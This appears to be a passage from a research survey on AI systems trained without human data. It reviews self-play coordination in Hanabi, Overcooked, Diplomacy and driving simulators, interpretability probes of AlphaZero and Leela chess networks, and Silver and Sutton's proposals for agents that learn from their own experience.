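where π₁ and π₂ are the strategy's instructions for each player. The first copy's fourth lever may be the second copy's seventh, so always choosing a 1-point lever earns 1/9. The tenth lever is the same for both and earns 0.9, so Other-Play settles on it. The method needs no human data, but the developer has to supply the list of symmetries.

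### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five coloured stacks, each from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can use a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number, and three wrong plays end the game. Hints are scarce, so good partners give them extra meanings.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other, a setup researchers call cross-play. Hu and colleagues trained twelve versions of each of four agents and measured the same effect.

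| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which of its own cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Judged by the first column alone, the four methods would look equally good. In one pair of self-play agents, one agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the colours during training, so a convention that depends on one colour no longer works. Agents can still learn conventions that don't depend on a particular colour. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

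Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, and told them nothing about the bots. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the best Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with a leading self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

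That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with versions that differed only in their random starting weights. Scoring well with such versions is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for playing well with people, since versions built to the same design may share habits that people don't have. Other-Play's score of 15.75 with people is close to the average of about 15.0 for an earlier hand-written bot. Pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

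People may also dislike a partner they score well with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), people played with a learned agent and a rule-based one without knowing which was which. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that they found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well. The learned agent was a version of Other-Play, so training designed to improve cross-play did not make it a partner people liked.

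A follow-up with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), found that the final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures of how the AI behaved. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires to measure cooperation between people and AI, based partly on data from 94 people who each played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned one. The learned agent had trained with the rule-based one, whose rules came from human play, so its training also drew on human knowledge.

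Using human games doesn't fully solve the problem. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes Hanabi agents that learned partly from human play. They generally worked better with non-experts, while experts, who had each played for over 500 hours, did clearly better with one another. Each group had only a few games, so this is only a trend.

### Overcooked

In the research version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both earn the same reward for each delivery. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

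*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test. Its method trains a network to imitate recorded human players, then trains an agent to work with that network. This lets the agent practise with something like a person, but the developer must first collect a lot of human play.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a varied set of simulated partners instead of human recordings. They trained a population of self-play agents and saved copies of each at several points in training. A new agent then learned to work with all of the copies, including the early, less skilled ones. With new human partners, agents trained by this method, called Fictitious Co-Play, scored significantly higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play or with a model that imitated people.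 Participants also strongly preferred them. This is strong evidence that a system can learn to cooperate with people without any human data.

The agents in a Fictitious Co-Play population differ in skill and habits but not in goals, because they are all trained on the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomato soups to the game and considered a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent kept adding onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. A developer can add partners with unusual preferences to the population, but only preferences the developer has thought of.

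*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) aimed for variety in the conventions themselves. The researchers tested four agents with 25 people. In one kitchen, only their agent beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner, and the margin was barely significant (p = 0.045). They found that people follow several conventions in that kitchen, so an agent that had learned only the most common one would still fail with some partners.

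### Diplomacy

Marcus predicted that a system could learn Diplomacy by playing copies of itself without learning to deal with people. Researchers have tested a version of that claim in "no-press" Diplomacy, where seven players move at the same time and can't talk, but have to cooperate to win a majority of the map's 34 supply centres.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human games. In a two-player, win-lose version of Diplomacy, DORA decisively beat top human players. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA overwhelmingly beat one bot of another kind, but one DORA playing against six copies of a bot that had learned from human games did slightly worse than earlier agents that had used human data. The researchers concluded that DORA had learned to play well within a style very unlike the human one. A network that started from human games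 and then received the same training beat the earlier bots in both settings.

Later agents stay close to human play throughout training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) penalizes an agent for departing from a network that imitates people. An agent trained this way can predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation does while playing much better. DeepNash used a similar penalty in Stratego, but its reference strategy came from its own training.

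### Driving: Gigaflow

Driving mixes the two kinds of game. Each driver wants to get somewhere, but nobody gains from a crash, and much of the coordination relies on conventions, such as which side of the road to use and who goes first.

Apple's Gigaflow is the largest attempt to learn driving by self-play. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single network with 6 million weights controls all of them. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the total under $8,000.

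The network never trained on human driving. Its reward combined reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the centre and direction of the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and braking and accelerating gently. The program gave every road user a different random weighting of these terms, so some drove cautiously, others often ran red lights, and a few drove against traffic. Each could see only its own weighting, so the network had to cope with unpredictable neighbours. Strouse and colleagues also used varied partners, but here the variety came from the reward. The maps were also randomly flipped, which probably taught the network to work out the direction of travel from the lanes instead of always driving on the left or right.

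The trained driving agent beat specialised systems on three standard benchmarks. In Waymax, which builds its scenes from recordings of real traffic, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the agent's fault.

The researchers also report an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in long simulations, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison is weak evidence of safety among people, because the other vehicles were all copies of the network, with their rewards set to put safety first. The figure is more like the 24 points that a Hanabi agent scores with its own training partner. The benchmark results are better evidence, but programs also controlled the traffic in those tests. The researchers say that claims about the physical world must wait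 for methods of moving the driver out of simulation.

### The attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for real streets in Tartu, Estonia. On one test in the CARLA simulator, their two networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93. The gap was smaller on Waymax, where their networks scored 93.6 and 96.4 and Gigaflow scored 99.2.

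The replication attempt used networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, which had 57 and 630 years of practice instead of 9,500. They trained on a map of Tartu, while Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's own maps. More computation might therefore close much of the gap, but some of the failures came from the reward.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations. Most occurred because their rule for when a car has entered a junction differed from CARLA's. In the other 16%, the car passed the light in the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only to crossing a line painted across the car's own lane.

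Their test of giving way resembles the lever game. In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction and would have collided if neither slowed down. None collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the stop lines from the network changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars had learned a way of taking turns that worked between them but ignored who had priority. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

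*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving system trained by self-play in different kinds of traffic. On 1,000 difficult scenes, it scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars also trained by self-play, 46.7 among cars following simple rules, and 38.8 among replays of recorded human drivers. The replayed cars can't react, which makes that last test hard for any system, and rule-based planners also scored poorly on it. But a network trained to imitate people got its best score there. The researchers conclude that self-play drivers with standard rewards adapt too closely to their training partners.

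### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to correct this. They kept the reward very simple, with +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. First they trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate a sample of recorded driving. Then they trained a new network by self-play from random weights, adding a penalty for differing from the anchor:

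loss = self-play loss + λ · Σ_a τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a))

Here τ(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, π(a) is the new network's probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, when a car is waiting to turn, the anchor might give "wait" a probability of 0.9 and "go" 0.1. A network with these probabilities reversed has a penalty of 1.76. A network that gives each action 0.5 has a penalty of 0.37, and the penalty is zero when the network's probabilities match the anchor's. On an empty road, both the anchor and the network would choose "go", so the penalty has no effect.

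The table shows results on 10,000 new scenes, in which the network drove one vehicle and everything else followed recordings of real traffic.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Trips completed without either kind of incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
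| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation alone | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation alone | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding thirty minutes of recorded driving to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much data didn't cut them further. The same recordings were nearly useless for imitation alone. The cars learned to drive through about 63 years of simulated self-play, and the recordings mostly influenced their driving style. Cars trained with the recordings kept longer gaps and gave way more often. They took 64 steps on average to finish a trip, compared with 38 for cars trained without them.

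The gain is smaller than the headline figure, though, because the anchored car left the road more than twice as often, and the share of clean trips hardly changed. The stronger argument for the anchor is that it made collisions less severe. In a separate count, a network trained by self-play alone caused 213 at-fault collisions, about 50 of them with a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely. An anchored network caused 62, about one of them that severe.

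The human drivers in this test were recordings, so they couldn't brake or yield in response to the network's car, and some of them hit it from behind. Networks trained directly against recordings did even better in the same test, with at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3%, but did worse when they drove with copies of themselves. Success with recordings is therefore poor evidence of success with people who react. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored networks' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

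Even the "no human data" row involves a little human data, because every scene the self-play cars practised in took its starting positions and destinations from recorded trips in Waymo's dataset. Gigaflow instead placed its cars at random.

### Doing without demonstrations

Other researchers have anchored self-play more heavily. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a large model of human driving as the anchor and raised a standard measure of realism from 0.710 to 0.741. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that anchoring requires maintaining a separate reference model and that, in an earlier method, it tied the driver to recorded behaviour when the driver could have explored beyond it.

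In October 2026, Chang, Wu and colleagues got similar realism with no demonstrations in *SHRED*. They trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together from random weights, giving each type its own way of moving and its own reward. On a 2024 version of the realism test, SHRED scored 0.721, against 0.717 for SPACeR and 0.690 for the earlier anchored method. Pure imitation scored highest, at 0.752. When all road users moved and earned rewards in the same way, SHRED's score fell to 0.686.

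Cooperative training with learned pedestrians and cyclists also improved the car's driving. On a test full of jaywalkers, blocked lanes and accidents, it scored 67.5, compared with 54.2 for a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists.

SHRED's designers wrote rewards by hand to supply the knowledge of human behavior that it did not take from recordings. They rewarded pedestrians for walking at a normal speed and keeping off the road, encouraged cyclists to ride near the edge of the lane, and doubled a car's collision penalty when it hit a pedestrian. They also note that matching recorded traffic isn't the same as behaving well, and they haven't tested SHRED on a road.

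All these drivers receive exact positions, so driving from camera images is another step towards real streets. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a self-play driver on simulated camera images and adapted it to real ones. It evaluated the driver on real-world benchmarks, which is not the same as testing it on a road with people.

### What a system barred from human data could use

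| Remedy | What people have to supply | How it fails | Allowed without human data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling symmetric parts (Other-Play) | A list of the symmetries | Some private conventions survive the relabelling | Yes |
| Varied partners (Strouse and colleagues; Gigaflow's random driving styles) | A way of varying them | Nobody in the population wants tomatoes | Yes |
| Reward design (Gigaflow, SHRED) | Rules and customs, written as rewards | Loopholes, and customs that are hard to define | Yes, but the rewards describe people's customs |
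| An anchor to human behaviour (Cornelisse and colleagues; Diplomacy) | Recordings of people | The system inherits the habits of the people recorded | No |

A developer could combine the first three approaches, as Gigaflow partly does. Training with varied partners has the best evidence from experiments with people, while the driving results still come from simulations.

None of the three can discover an arbitrary convention. If people always pull the seventh lever, self-play can't reveal this, because the game is the same whichever lever they use. But very little information is missing. Choosing one lever out of nine takes about 3.2 bits, and watching one person play once would raise the average score from 0.11 to 1. This is probably also why half an hour of driving helped so much. Most of what a driver needs to know follows from physics and the wish to avoid a crash, and only a little depends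 on local custom.

A developer who can't use recordings can sometimes write down the remaining human conventions, as SHRED's designers did. But Sisask and colleagues say they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line, and they suggest adding human data for such cases. Another option is to let people learn the machine's conventions. The players in Hu and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the bots' habits, and a page of explanation might have raised their scores, though the researchers didn't test this.

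The safety objection to a small anchor is more about principle than quantity. Thirty minutes of steering and braking contain almost nothing about what people believe. But the anchor is a learnt representation of what people do, so it counts as a human model under Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, and a developer who allows one has to decide how much more to allow. This question arises in driving, where the system must share its partners' habits, but not in bridge design or theorem proving. The difference supports Shah's view that the task largely determines how much a system has to learn about people.

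## Looking inside self-trained systems for human concepts

Developers who want a system to know little about people need a way to check what it knows. Hubinger's STEM AI proposal relied on tools that read a network's internal activity, and Garrabrant hoped that people could one day distinguish a system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans. Most of the evidence on how well such tools work for systems trained without human data comes from board games.

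### Reading a concept with a probe

In this research, a concept is usually something a short program can calculate from a position. In chess, one example is the bishop pair, which a player has when one bishop stands on light squares and another on dark squares. To test whether a network represents it, a researcher labels perhaps 100,000 positions with 1 if the player to move has a bishop pair and 0 if not. The network then processes each position, and the researcher records the activity of one layer, which is a long list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on. Finally, the researcher trains a probe, a simple model that gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

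g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training changes only the probe's weights. If the probe then labels new positions correctly, the layer contains the concept in a form that is easy to read. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the concept on its own.

A probe's high accuracy means little without controls. A probe trained on the raw board shows whether the concept could be read directly from the input, and one trained on the activations of an untrained network shows whether random weights would have done as well. Training a probe on random labels shows whether it can score well on arbitrary labels. For the board game Hex, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) also rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. The shuffled boards contained the same information but no meaningful patterns, so the study credited the network only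 with the accuracy above that on shuffled boards.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. The probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept, or the network may compute the concept without using it. A better test is to intervene by changing the network's internal activity and checking whether its output changes as expected.

Othello-GPT learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever receiving a picture of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that for versions trained on machine-generated games, a small probe recovered the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate as low as about 2%, while similar probes failed on a network with random weights. To test whether the network uses this internal board to choose moves, an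 intervention edits the activity so that the probe reads a board with one square changed. If the network then predicts moves that fit the altered board, it is using the internal board.

A researcher can't always change one concept in a position without changing another. In chess, if a queen shields its king from an attacking piece, moving the queen out of that piece's reach also puts the king in check. Editing the network's activity directly avoids this, but it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its output may then be meaningless.

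### What AlphaZero's chess network contains

AlphaZero makes a good test case because it learned chess only from games against itself, whereas a network trained on human games may have copied any human concepts it represents. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed AlphaZero's network without the search. They took some concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), from the hand-written evaluation rules of the chess program Stockfish 8, and wrote another 116 themselves for features such as pins and pawn structure. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in a million-step training run.

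Probes could detect many human concepts in the trained network. For most concepts, the probes scored poorly until about step 32,000, 3% of the way through training. After that, accuracy rose quickly with depth over the first layers and levelled off by about the tenth.

The researchers also tested which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who was winning. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, mattered early in training. King safety, mobility and threats became important only at around 32,000 training steps. By 128,000 steps, the implied values of the pieces were close to those that beginners learn from books.

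Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author, reached similar conclusions by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, before he had seen the other results. He thought that the version from step 16,000 lost to the version from step 32,000 because it misjudged material, and that later versions improved mainly in king safety.

A longer early version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), describes the failures in more detail. Probes captured some concepts poorly in every layer. Most of these involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. This may be because the probes were designed to use as few numbers as possible and so struggle with a concept spread over many pieces. Other concepts could be read from early layers but less well from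 later ones, perhaps because the network used them as intermediate steps.

AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human openings. The table gives the variety of first moves in bits and as the number of equally likely moves that would give the same variety.

| Player | Variety of first moves | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
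| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top players, late 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

People at first nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn and slowly broadened their choices, while AlphaZero began with every opening move and narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that the human records come from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes games it played at beginner level.

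Separate training runs also led to different move preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, people regard two replies as about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, and the remaining two gave the other reply 89–93%.

### Concepts in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain across the board. One of the first patterns players learn is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Lovering and colleagues probed an AlphaZero-style network for nine such concepts. They also set up boards on which the player could win only by using the concept, a more direct test than probing of whether the network uses it.

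By the end of training, the system could use all the patterns that help a player connect. The search passed tests of these patterns earlier in training than the network did, which suggests that the search discovers a concept and training then builds it into the network. Concepts that could win the game at once were easiest to read in the final layers, and those that would help only later in the middle layers. The study didn't alter the network's activity, so it doesn't show whether the representations it found caused the winning moves.

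### Looking ahead without a search program

A network trained on the results of search might learn to do some searching itself. McGrath and colleagues saw a hint of this in AlphaZero's network, which represented whether the opponent could deliver checkmate on the next move. The best evidence comes from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), who studied a Leela Chess Zero network with search switched off in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. That network had been trained on search results from an earlier Leela network.

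The researchers used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, then gives checkmate with a rook. To find where the network stored the rook move, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle in which a different move was best. They then used activation patching, copying the network's activity for a single square from the altered puzzle into its calculation for the original.

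Patching the square where the piece would land two moves later (the rook's square in the example) typically reduced the probability of the right first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered one and the first move's destination, would have reduced it only to about 37%. The researchers found one attention head that often passed information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the probability from 50% to 18% or less in over 10% of the puzzles.

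A probe also predicted where the piece would land two moves later with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this result is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

The researchers picked puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary positions. Many of the puzzles involved sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. They also tested only whether the network follows one line of play, not whether it compares several as a search program does. A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), argues that learned habits can override look-ahead in a chess network. A system may therefore have an ability that isn't always visible in its moves.

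### Concepts that human games lack

Probes find only concepts that someone has already labelled. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people might not have. They had some reason to expect such concepts, because in one late layer AlphaZero's representations of positions from its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from grandmaster games. The raw positions showed no such difference.

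Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one that it rejected. It looks for a vector v, a list of weights with as few nonzero entries as possible, that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations in the preferred and rejected lines. A vector that does this represents something the preferred plan increases, such as piece activity, though the method doesn't provide a name for it. The researchers used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas learned late in training.

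They then applied two filters. For teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in puzzles based on the concept, trained it on some of the puzzles, and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if training on its puzzles helped more than training on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. For novelty, they tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept the vectors that AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 passed both filters.

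Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts without being given a description of them. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
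| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses imply at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain, though probably still real.

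What the grandmasters learned is less clear. The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so they may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. Answers were also counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's, so learning to imitate its style would count as success.

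In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had moved it to directly. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Each idea was familiar, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. The discovered concepts may therefore be new combinations of familiar ideas, and less alien than the word "superhuman" suggests.

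### Does the game force these concepts?

The overlap may exist because any strong chess player has to learn certain concepts, or because researchers label human concepts and therefore find those.

The controls rule out the simplest version of the labelling explanation, that a probe will find anything it is trained to find. Agreement between independent sources also suggests that the concepts come from the game. A second AlphaZero run developed the same chess concepts in much the same pattern, and its piece values match those that people worked out independently. Separate runs disagreed where the game favours neither option, as with the two replies in the Ruy Lopez. One would expect both the agreement and the disagreement if the rules determine whatever matters for winning and chance determines the rest.

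But neither fact shows how much of the network human concepts cover. McGrath and colleagues also split each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without using labels. Some were easy to interpret, such as a count of the opponent's pieces that could reach each square, but most of those in later layers remain unexplained. Their test positions came from human games, so they could have missed concepts that matter only in positions people rarely reach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network, where probes for human concepts reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

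Learning to play the game probably requires basic concepts such as material and threats, but much of the computation closer to the choice of move probably has no human name yet. Nobody has measured how much of what these systems learn falls into each group.

### Concepts about the game and concepts about people

Every concept that McGrath and colleagues labelled is a fact about the board, so their probes couldn't have found a concept about people. The same is true of the Hex and Leela studies. Schut and colleagues didn't choose their concepts in advance, but they looked for plans on the board. None of these studies reports a concept about people in a system trained from scratch, and none was a serious search for one.

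The closest finding is that these networks represent what an opponent could do next. That requires only knowledge of the rules, and the opponent in training was always a copy of the network. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's play differs from people's partly because people take advantage of an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. Self-play gave AlphaZero no reason to learn about a tired opponent. The hidden-general tracker in the Generals.io agent also represents a fact about the game, although it is a fact the opponent knows.

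Unlike a self-trained network, a network trained on human games can learn about the people who played them. Adam Karvonen found in 2024 that Chess-GPT, a language model that learned chess from written records of games, estimated how skilled the players were because this helped it predict their moves. AlphaGo Zero's network also predicted about half of professional players' moves without training on any of them, but it didn't need a concept of people to do so, because it was trained to find good moves and professionals look for them too.

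Showing that a concept is absent is much harder than showing that it is present. The pawn concepts may have been in AlphaZero's network in a form that the probes couldn't detect. A probe for a concept about people would also need examples in which that concept varies, and chess positions provide almost none. This hardly matters for a system whose inputs are only chess positions, but it matters more for one that drives among people or learns from their oversight, where a failed probe would be weak evidence that the system knows nothing about them.

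## Learning from the agent's own experience in the open world

Most of the systems described so far learned in a closed setting, such as a board game, a proof assistant or a simulator. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, are two of the best-known advocates of learning without human data, and they want to move beyond such settings. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI agents will soon learn mainly by acting in the world and observing the results.

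### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton think developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human text that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. They also doubt that more text would be enough, since it wouldn't contain discoveries people haven't made, such as new theorems. Imitation also passes on mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and only experiments could have corrected it. Data generated by a fixed procedure is limited too, because a strong learner soon outgrows it, whereas an agent's own experience gets harder as the agent improves, as AlphaZero's games did.

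The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would differ from a chatbot in four ways:

- **Streams of experience.** The agent keeps learning for months or years and doesn't start afresh with each conversation. It can accept a short-term cost for a long-term goal, such as teaching someone a language.
- **Actions and observations.** The agent uses computers, sensors and laboratory equipment directly, as well as exchanging text with a user.
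- **Grounded rewards.** The reward comes from the measured consequences of an action, such as an exam result or the strength of a new material.
- **Planning.** The agent learns a model of the world and uses it to predict what its actions will do, for example how a user's sleep will change if she joins a gym. It may reason in forms other than human language.

The argument depends most on grounded rewards, which are based on the results of an action. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it will reward only recipes that already look good to an expert. Someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty can reward a recipe the expert would have rejected. The eater's reward is grounded even though it comes from a person, because it depends on how the cake turned out.

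Users want different things, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that adapts to each user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

R = w₁ · (hours slept) + w₂ · (steps walked) − w₃ · (resting heart rate)

The agent tries to increase R every day. Now and then the user reports how satisfied she is, and the system adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If she says the programme is exhausting her, the system lowers the weight on steps. A little human feedback could therefore direct much learning that otherwise needs no human supervision.

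Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof. By their account, it began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with Lean. The 100,000 figure leaves out the human text used to pretrain the network. AlphaProof is good evidence that self-generated experience can go beyond human examples, but it had an exact, automatic checker, so it is weak evidence about domains without one. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones.

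### Two companies, two routes

Silver and Sutton have since founded separate companies with different plans. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major funding) to date. The company's stated aim is superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Four of the six cofounders who joined by September had worked with Silver at DeepMind. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate and compete.

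*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, which co-led the investment, describes the company's plan to build a "superlearner". The system would discover everything through its own experience "in a world built to teach it", from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs, with no pretraining and no imitation. This is training from scratch in the strict sense, and the plan is far more ambitious than any system so far.

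Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, whereas AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games.

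Oak Lab's approach rests on the "big world" hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Sutton and Javed explain the hypothesis in Sequoia's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). The world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't fully model each other, so neither can fully model the world. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations that suit the part of the world it is in, and keep learning when it moves to another. A frozen copy of AlphaZero will play chess just as well in ten years because the rules won't have changed, but a frozen personal assistant will get worse as its user changes jobs or falls ill.

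The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network already knew. Sutton thinks it can be cured. The abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture* (2025) proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to a new example. Suppose a new example pushes two weights equally hard. If a weight important to an old skill has a step size of 0.0001 and a spare weight has a step size of 0.1, the spare weight moves 1,000 times as far. Sutton and Javed would also keep adding new units with random weights to the network, because training uses up the variety it starts with.

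Javed says these methods can't simply start from an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. He also expects the new approach to perform worse than current ones before it performs better. He thinks the power target is beyond current hardware, because storing a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts.

Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Oak Lab therefore objects to frozen weights rather than to pretraining, while Ineffable's investors say it would use no human examples at all.

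### Should the agent learn in a simulator?

Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that a program that generates data can only describe a tiny world, without details such as the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Javed adds that somebody has to decide which data is worth generating. To teach a drone to navigate by echo, as a bat does, a company would need experts who already knew how to design the right data, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

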